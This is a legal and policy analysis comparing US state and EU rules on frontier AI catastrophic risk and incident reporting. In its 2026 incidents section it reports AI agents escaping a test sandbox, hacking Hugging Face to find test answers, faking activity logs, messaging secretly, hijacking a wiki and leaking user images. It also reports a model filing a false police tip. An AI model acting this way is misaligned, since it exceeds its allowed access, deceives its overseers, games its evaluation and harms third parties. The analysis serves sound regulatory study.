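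An ordinary malfunction probably would not qualify under any of the three routes. Suppose a hospital used a frontier model to set drug doses and a fault killed 60 patients. The harm would be large enough, but the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a listed crime or escaped anyone's control.

### What the states exclude

Both states exclude four things:

- **Public information.** A risk does not count if it comes from information that is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model.
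- **Lawful activity of the federal government.** This would cover lawful military use, for example, but not the activities of a state or foreign government.
- **Non-material contribution.** Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it.
- **Lost equity value.** If a cyberattack did $300 million of damage to a company's systems and its shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $300 million would count. New York puts this rule in a section of its own, the New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026).

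The exclusion for public information reflects advice from Governor Newsom's expert group, which told legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older technology. In its bill analysis, *SB 53* (September 2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compares a frontier model with a search engine. A search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one.

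The committee's evidence for this is suggestive but limited. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and protocols for making them within an hour. The exercise did not test whether the students could follow those protocols in a laboratory. The committee also cites an AI system that generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours, but that system was specialised for drug design and would not be a foundation model under the state laws.

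California's whistleblower provisions use a wider version of the definition, in which the risk can come from any foundation model. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

### How the state definition changed

New York copied California's definition almost word for word in its chapter amendment (*A. 9449* in the Assembly). New York's original text used a different term, "critical harm", and set the casualty figure at 100.

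California's bill also started with a threshold of 100. The same Assembly committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes a draft that was broader than the final law in most other respects.

| | California draft, July 2025 | New York's first text | Both states now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Harm must come from | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | No such limit | One incident |
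| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | Only if the model commits a crime without meaningful human intervention | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by a model | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Evading control | Yes | Not a separate route | Yes |

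Halving the casualty figure broadened California's definition, but most of the other changes narrowed it, as concessions to the bill's opponents.

Under New York's first text, harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The current test is only whether the developer's activities would "materially contribute" to the harm, which leaves more for a court to decide.

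Illinois also uses the figure of 50 and includes loss of control, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### The EU definition

The EU definition is in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a page that reproduces the AI Act's definitions. A systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
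- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build a model into their products.

The Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a remote chance of disaster can matter as much as a likely but smaller harm.

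The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the EU definition partly serves the same purpose as the states' exclusion for public information. If a much weaker model could cause the same harm just as easily, a provider can argue that the risk is not systemic. This argument is strongest for problems such as biased answers, which older models also give.

The European Commission's *Recital 110*, which reproduces the explanatory passage on systemic risk, mentions bias, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy alongside weapons and cyberattacks, as well as a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles, so a provider would still have to check whether a particular kind of bias meets the definition of systemic risk.

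Other documents use the term "systemic risk" differently from EU law. The *International AI Safety Report*, which California's committee summarises, applies it to risks that arise from widespread use of AI, such as job losses and dependence on a few companies. The report puts biological weapons in a different category, but EU law treats them as a leading example of systemic risk.

### The four risks that signatories always assess

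The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns the definition into a procedure. Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** This covers accidents as well as attacks, and includes making it much easier for people to acquire or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control.** Humans could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
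- **Cyber offence.** A model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

A signatory has to examine each of these risks, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It can conclude that its model isn't dangerous in any of these ways.

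### How signatories look for other risks

The Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four. A signatory first lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment, animal welfare and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. The signatory must also consider past incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office.

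The signatory then analyses each risk on the list, partly by checking for the three features in the legal definition. The Code adds six characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, such as harm that happens quickly, sets off other harms or is hard to reverse. The signatory also looks at how the risk might arise from the model's capabilities, its tendencies (such as making things up) and the way people can access and use it. It keeps the risks it judges systemic and writes scenarios for how each could happen.

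The risk that people become emotionally dependent on chatbots belongs on the initial list because public mental health is among the Code's examples. Its reach could be very large if many companies build companion apps on the same model. It is harder to decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. One provider might conclude that it is, because better models are more persuasive and hold more convincing conversations. But people also become attached to much simpler chatbots, so another provider might drop the risk from its list.

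The Code therefore leaves signatories a lot of discretion outside the four specified risks. Providers that haven't signed have even more discretion, because the Act requires them to assess systemic risks but doesn't give them a fixed list. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code still indicates how much depth and rigour regulators might expect from non-signatories.

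### The definitions side by side

| | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No figure; significant impact on the EU market |
| One incident required | Yes | No |
| How the harm happens | Three listed routes | Any route; signatories always assess four risks |
| What the law protects | Life, physical safety and property | Health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole |
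| Humans misusing a model | Mainly through weapons | Yes |
| Accidents | Mainly if the model evades control | Yes |

The EU definition is broader in almost every row of the table, but the four risks specified in the Code do not explicitly include extortion or theft by a model acting alone, which is on the states' list. A signatory to the Code could still identify such conduct as a risk to economic security or treat it as a form of loss of control.

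The weapons categories also differ. The state definitions cover only "expert-level" assistance, so a model that gave thousands of novices basic but useful help might not meet that standard. Under the Code, the test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors.

CSIS lists infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm as the EU's counterpart to the states' casualty and damage thresholds. That list comes from the EU AI Act's definition of a *serious incident*, which is used for reporting. A single death can be a serious incident without showing that a model poses a systemic risk.

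### Four cases

| Case | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign that manipulates millions of voters | Not catastrophic | Signatories always assess this risk |
| Cyberattack directed by humans with AI help | Probably not catastrophic | Signatories always assess this risk |
| 30 deaths in one incident | Below the casualty threshold | Depends on the cause and whether it could spread |
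| Thousands of injuries from separate small harms | Not catastrophic | Possibly systemic, if the provider identifies the risk |

Suppose a political group uses a frontier model to run 200,000 fake accounts that hold personal conversations with voters, and this changes the result of a national election. The state definition doesn't apply because nobody is injured and no property is lost. It still wouldn't apply if riots after the election killed 100 people, because the model would not have done any of the three things it lists.

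The Code's description of harmful manipulation fits this case closely, as it refers to personalised targeting, long conversations and people who don't realise that someone is influencing them. If the election were in Brazil, its effect on the EU market would be doubtful, but the provider would still have to assess the risk because someone could use the same capability in Europe.

Suppose a criminal group uses a model to find software flaws and write attack code, while its members choose the targets and approve each step. The attack does $2 billion of damage to computer systems, which exceeds the states' threshold for property damage. But the definition also requires an absence of "meaningful human oversight", and the criminals supervised the model throughout. The definition doesn't require the oversight to be well-intentioned.

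The result might change if the group gave the model a general goal and left it running for a week. Many real attacks could fall between these two cases, with humans choosing the target and a model carrying out most of the attack. CSIS describes reports that Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities autonomously. However, finding a vulnerability is not itself a cyberattack, and humans might direct any attack that follows.

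California's July draft would have covered this case because it included assisting in a cyberattack. The Code covers it under cyber offence. The gap may affect legal duties more than testing, because a model that is very useful to human attackers may also be able to attack on its own, and the state laws also require developers to assess that risk.

If extremists used a model's expert help to make a chemical weapon and killed 30 people, the deaths alone would fall below the casualty threshold in California and New York. Another 21 serious injuries would bring the total to 51, which would meet the threshold.

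However, catastrophic risk concerns what could happen. If the weapon would have killed 500 people in a more crowded building, the attack is strong evidence of a foreseeable risk above the threshold. The developer could not reasonably leave that risk out of its assessments just because the attack killed 30 people.

The EU has no casualty threshold, and this attack falls under the first of the Code's specified risks. But thirty deaths would not always indicate a systemic risk. If a model controlling machinery in one factory failed because the factory had installed it wrongly, the problem might not spread beyond that factory. A fault in the model itself could recur in every product built on it.

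Suppose a model gives slightly wrong advice about medicines, and 4,000 people suffer serious injuries over a year, each after a separate conversation. The total is 80 times the states' figure of 50, but the injuries did not come from a single incident, and the model has not done any of the things listed in the states' definitions.

The single-incident rule also matters for crimes that are on the list. If a model acting alone defrauded 100,000 people of $15,000 each, or $1.5 billion in total, lawyers could argue about whether this was one incident or 100,000. California's July draft would have made it easier to add the losses together, because a "scheme, or course of conduct" was enough.

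In the EU, wrong medical advice could be a systemic risk to public health. It is not one of the four specified risks, so a signatory would have to identify it itself and decide that it was specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider might argue that it is not, because weaker models make more medical errors. The counterargument is that people rely more on advanced models because they are usually right.

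### Reasons for a narrow definition

A narrow definition concentrates effort on the worst outcomes. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer that also had to assess its models for bias, misinformation and privacy might give the weapons tests less attention. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), notes that SB 53 puts catastrophic risk ahead of those more immediate concerns. Other laws already cover some of these concerns, such as discrimination and privacy.

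Supporters can also argue that a definition with figures and a closed list is easier to apply. A developer can quickly rule out election manipulation without deciding how much harm to democracy is significant. The figures are less helpful than they seem, because nobody can reliably forecast whether an attack would kill 40 people or 60. The three routes therefore probably affect what developers test more than the casualty threshold does.

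### Reasons for a broad definition

The main argument for a broad definition is that some serious harms never produce a single disaster. Manipulation, for example, can affect millions of people without injuring any of them. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised this risk when analysing a bill that does not cover it. The committee described research finding that chatbots can be more persuasive than humans, especially when they have personal information, and warned that exploiting this at scale could undermine democratic institutions.

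The committee also noted that deepfakes, bias and privacy violations had already caused harm, while experts still disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. The state laws therefore leave out some of the best-documented harms. Legislators can defend this choice by arguing that the risks they included are so severe that they should act before there is proof, which for a pandemic caused with AI would come only after it had started.

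The breadth of the EU rules makes them less predictable, because two careful providers could study the same model and list different systemic risks. The AI Office would then have to decide whether each list was reasonable. The four specified risks reduce this problem by giving every signatory the same minimum list. They seem a sensible compromise, particularly because they include manipulation and human-directed cyberattacks, two large-scale dangers that the state definition mostly leaves out.

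### Do company frameworks cover the wider EU list?

There is only incomplete evidence that companies' published safety frameworks cover the wider EU list. In a 2025 study cited by CSIS, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several public frameworks with the Code's safety measures and found substantial alignment. But many of those measures concern process, such as when to test a model and who is responsible for it, so a framework could match them well and still barely address manipulation or fundamental rights.

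Testing has been patchy even for risks on both the state and EU lists. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *AI Safety Index* found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. CSET concluded in 2025 that providers appeared selective about which risks they addressed. Both findings predate the main enforcement powers, so companies may have improved since.

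Outsiders will find it hard to check how well developers cover the risks that only the EU includes. The state laws require large developers to publish frameworks, but these need to address only catastrophic risk. Under the Code, developers give the full framework to the AI Office and publish a summary only in limited circumstances. A company could therefore assess election manipulation thoroughly for the AI Office and publish nothing about it.

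## Which events must be reported?

California and New York require frontier developers to report four kinds of event, which both laws call *critical safety incidents*. Three of the four involve harm that has already happened. The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to report *serious incidents*. A single death can be enough for an event to qualify, but the EU's definition also excludes most malfunctions that hurt nobody. These definitions were first seriously tested in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

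### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois all define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Any of these events qualifies:

- **Weight theft or tampering.** Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
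- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

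The injury doesn't have to be serious. A developer would have to report tampering with a model's weights if one person broke a wrist as a result. It would not have to report a foreign intelligence service copying the weights of the world's most capable model if nobody was harmed. The developer might never learn what the thieves did with their copy, and so never know whether the theft had become reportable.

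The catastrophe category is ambiguous. It most naturally means harm on the scale that defines a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage), and Arnold and Llerena read it that way. On this reading, a developer whose model helped extremists kill 30 people with a chemical weapon would have no duty to report the attack, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model. A court might read the category more broadly, since SB 53 includes an instruction to construe it liberally, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

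Neither California nor New York defines "loss of control". Property damage alone doesn't count as loss of control, so a model that escaped and did $900 million of damage to other companies' computers would not qualify unless someone was also hurt.

Only the deception category requires no harm, but it has several conditions. The deception must be against the developer, so a model that deceives a customer or another company doesn't qualify. It is also unclear what "materially increased" risk should be compared with. A developer that had already rated its model as capable of large cyberattacks might argue that the deception revealed nothing new. This category is easy to overlook. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August 2026 hearing, summarises SB 53's reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury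 and damage above $1 billion, and omits deception.

The report can be very brief. The state forms must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

### The mismatch inside SB 53

SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident." Under that definition, theft of model weights counts if it results in death, injury, or property damage or loss. The chapter also covers all foundation models, including those trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

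Suppose thieves copy the weights of a developer's small model and use them to defraud a bank of $2 million. This is a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter, but the developer doesn't have to report it. Even without the fraud, copying the weights might count as a loss of property, since they are valuable trade secrets, but the chapter doesn't define property.

In practice, the wider definition mainly affects which employees are protected, because a "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who guards the small model's weights could therefore qualify.

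California uses a separate test to decide which of the engineer's disclosures to protect. It covers disclosures about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the frontier AI rules. The developer in this example broke none of those rules by keeping the theft secret, so an engineer who told the Attorney General might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of other legal violations.

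Nothing in the act explains the mismatch, which may be left over from an earlier draft. Legislators did change the whistleblower chapter late, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that those amendments narrowed which employees it protects. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

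### Serious incidents in the EU

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it has one of these results, whether "directly or indirectly":

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
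- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. The definition also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, but the reporting duty for systemic-risk models falls on the company that provides the underlying model. That company may learn of an incident only from a customer or a journalist.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

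Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice covers the same duty in more detail. It also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to their models, even if nobody is hurt. These include cyberattacks, theft of the weights, and a model copying out its own weights. Article 3(49) of the Act doesn't list such breaches, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it must report a theft only if one of the listed harms follows.

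The Code also calls for much more information than the states do. A report should describe the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the provider's response, and include a root cause analysis.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The Code doesn't require signatories to report near misses on their own, but a report on a serious incident should include any related patterns from the signatory's monitoring, such as data on near misses. A signatory may also have to reassess its safety framework if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable.

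### What New York dropped

New York's first text defined a reportable "safety incident" much more broadly than the current law. Besides actual critical harm, it covered four kinds of event that might have hurt nobody, as long as they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

- a frontier model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested
- theft, accidental release, malicious use or escape of the model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
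- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of the model

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a very similar list.

New York's legislators dropped the list with the rest of the original text when they adopted California's wording to create a shared standard. There is no sign that they rejected the list on its merits. Governor Hochul's complaint that the original bill was not specific enough is partly fair here, because developers could have disagreed about which control failures were "critical" and how much evidence of increased risk was enough. But the current deception category also depends on increased risk, so it has the same problem.

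The wording New York adopted was itself a compromise. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. DIGIT might restore some events from New York's old list by using its power to add reporting requirements.

### Five test events

| Event | California and New York | New York's first text | EU AI Act | Code of Practice |
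|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen, nobody injured | No | Yes, if it showed increased risk | Only if it seriously harms property | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| Hospital system disrupted | Only if loss of control or weight tampering injures someone, or the harm is catastrophic | Possibly, if a control failed or the model acted on its own | Yes, if serious and irreversible, or if a patient suffers serious harm | As under the Act, and also if a serious cybersecurity breach was involved |
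| One user's death | Only if it results from loss of control or weight theft or tampering | Probably not | Yes, if an AI system led to it | Yes |
| Deception during internal use | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably, if it showed increased risk | No, unless a listed harm follows | No, unless it involves a serious breach |
| Rights violation at scale | No | No | Yes | Yes |

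In the hospital case, the disruption would probably be irreversible if a model deleted patient records that had no backups, but probably not if staff restored everything the next morning. If a delayed operation seriously harmed a patient, the event would be reportable in the EU whether or not the records were restored. In California and New York, the same injury would count only if it resulted from something like a loss of control, not an ordinary software fault.

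Suppose a single user dies by suicide after weeks of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm. The state laws don't cover this, because the developer never lost control of the model in any usual sense and nobody accessed its weights without authorization. In the EU, the provider would have to consider whether the conversations "indirectly" led to the death. An indirect link is hard to establish, but the Act doesn't require the model to be the only cause.

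California and New York require more than the EU in only one case, which is deception during internal use. For example, a model that a company uses for its own research might disable the monitoring software and hide that it did so, and engineers might notice before anything else happens. California and New York require a report if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU doesn't, because its list of harms doesn't include this kind of deception.

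It is less clear how large a rights violation has to be. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk AI systems. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that under this draft, infringements are reportable only if they significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. Examples include recruitment software that discriminates and credit scoring that excludes people from certain areas. Providers of general-purpose models may well follow the guidance too, because the same definition applies to them.

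### The 2026 agent incidents

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. The California State Assembly's paper cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

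Anthropic then reviewed its own past tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It disclosed them at the end of July, as ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported.

More cases involving OpenAI's agents became public in September. Researchers found that agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and used it to post about 18,000 messages to one another. Other researchers reported that agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

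| Incident | Reportable in California? | Known report to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Cal OES says no | Yes |
| Anthropic's three cases | Probably not | None known |
| German wiki | Probably not | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | Probably not | No formal report as of mid-September |

### Did California require a report?

At the hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later quoted a spokesperson as saying that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

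Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so whether the event must be reported depends on the deception category. State law applies to frontier models before release, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI had not released one of the models.

SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena's reading, that the exclusion does not cover OpenAI's evaluation, therefore fits the text better than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

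When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research provided more evidence. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive technique for getting around a developer's monitoring. Snow had given Cal OES's view more than two weeks before these findings came out.

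The remaining condition is a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think it is the hardest to meet, because a breach with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. But the definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control, and this incident involved both. The condition also concerns what an event reveals about future harm, so the amount of damage already done isn't decisive. The case for a mandatory report therefore seems stronger than Cal OES's answer suggests, though a court could reasonably decide either way.

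Anthropic's incidents fit the deception category less well. Its models reached the internet because the test environment was misconfigured, so there is less reason to think they deceived the company to get there.

New York's duties begin only in January 2027, so none of these events was reportable there. Because its definition is identical, a similar breach next year would raise the same questions.

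The public can't check whether OpenAI or anyone else has filed a report in California. Cal OES offers developers a confidential channel on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. OpenAI told law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach, according to a spokesperson cited by KQED. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed.

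### Did the EU require a report?

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Lawyers and policy groups disagree about whether it had to.

cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from a European think tank, argues that there was no clear duty. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and cep reads the reporting duty as covering only models already on the market. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and OpenAI had planned a closed test.

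*After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, by DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had reporting duties for that model. OpenAI might reply that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. One of the Act's recitals weakens that reply by referring to serious incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model. Commitment 9 also covers a model's whole lifecycle, which in the Commission's view starts with the main training run.

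The breach must also qualify as a serious incident. It killed nobody, and it is doubtful whether the damage to Hugging Face amounted to "serious harm to property". The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better, and OpenAI has signed the Code. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. It would be much harder to show that an escape was reportable if it involved only unreleased models and the company hadn't signed the Code.

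The other OpenAI incidents show how much depends on the company's own judgement. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about RubyGems. Euractiv also says OpenAI filed none about the German wiki, and suggests the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, had earlier reported the opposite about the wiki. The two outlets may be describing the same filing, since the Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not give the date.

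Even a cautious company would find it hard to decide whether to report the agents' takeover of the wiki. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so the Act's list doesn't obviously apply. The takeover might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, depending on how the agents got in and how much importance the AI Office gives to a disused website.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI's agents put 53 of ChatGPT users' images online. If any of the users were in Europe, this may have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But 53 images would probably not be a large-scale infringement under the Commission's draft guidance. The state definitions don't cover leaks of this kind.

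No report to the AI Office about Anthropic's three cases appears to be public. The office has asked both companies for information about their incidents (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

### Should developers have to report near misses?

The main argument against requiring these reports is how many there would be. Mills writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator might consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. If developers had to report 20,000 such episodes a year, Cal OES would receive about 55 a day and could easily miss the few that mattered.

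In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and the police never received it. A more convincing tip might have made an innocent person a suspect. No law required Anthropic to report the incident to a regulator. If the model was below the compute threshold in the state laws, those laws might not have required a report even if someone had been seriously injured.

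Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveal a failure of safety or security. Developers could combine less urgent cases into periodic reports, which would reduce the burden on them and on the agencies that receive the reports. Arnold and Llerena also object that, under the deception category, a developer must decide whether an event involved deception and increased risk before it has to report, even though answering those questions is often the reason for an investigation.

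*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose agents were involved and the companies those agents hacked. Even when a developer does report an incident, as OpenAI did in the EU, nothing requires an independent investigation. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI let them, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

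Some developers now support broader rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, it announced an internal framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour more quickly. This may produce more information, but a company can change its own framework at any time. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

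The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would make some near misses reportable. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the LessWrong forum, counts four kinds of critical safety incident in the bill, three of which require no harm. If Congress passed the bill, Cal OES and DIGIT could accept federal reports in place of state ones, because both state laws let them designate federal rules that are at least as strict. A developer that chose federal reporting would have to report events that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out.

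## How long does a developer have to report an incident?

California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The EU's AI Act doesn't specify a number of days for reporting serious incidents involving systemic-risk models, but the voluntary Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. These reporting periods start at different moments, so the shortest doesn't always end first.

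| Regime | Time allowed | Starting point | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Cal OES |
| New York | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | DIGIT |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| All three states, if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | Discovering the danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
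| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

### Starting points in the three states

Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. A California Assembly analysis described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. If a model injured someone on March 1 and its developer found out on June 1, the report would be due by June 16 under the final text. Under the limit described in the analysis, it would have been due by March 16, before the developer knew about the injury.

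SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so a developer that suspects an incident on Monday and confirms it on Friday could argue that the reporting period starts on Friday. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor ordered new safety rules in September, but an order to agencies can't change a statutory deadline.

New York's law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), starts the reporting period when a developer determines that an incident occurred "or" when it has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one did. A developer will nearly always have those facts before it makes a formal determination, so whichever starting point controls, the other adds almost nothing. The earlier deadline is safer to follow, because it prevents a company from gaining time by delaying its formal determination.

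Reports in New York go to DIGIT. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives its full name as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the reasonable-belief test. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe its 72-hour window as matching New York's. The windows are the same length, but a developer in Illinois has less room to argue about when the 72 hours began. Illinois developers must also report directly to the Attorney General, who can sue them. In New York, DIGIT must consider passing a report on, but it decides whether to do so.

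### The 24-hour warning

All three states have a shorter deadline for emergencies. When a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours from discovering the danger to tell an appropriate authority. That might be the police if someone is about to use a weapon, or a public health agency if someone has released a pathogen.

This warning is separate from the ordinary report because it has to reach somebody who can protect the people in danger. DIGIT is part of a financial regulator and can't send police or ambulances. Cal OES coordinates emergency responses, so it might be an appropriate authority for some incidents, but local services will often be able to act sooner. The laws don't prescribe a form for the warning, so a phone call may be enough. They don't excuse the developer from filing the ordinary report afterwards.

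The duty to warn applies only to critical safety incidents, and a loss of control doesn't become one until it has killed or injured somebody. If an agent took over a hospital's ventilators but hadn't yet harmed a patient, a responsible developer would call the hospital and the police. But these laws would not clearly require it to warn anyone, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

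### The EU's deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. The explanatory passage on this duty, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, uses the same phrase and also sets no specific deadline. Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's Code of Practice provides the specific deadlines.

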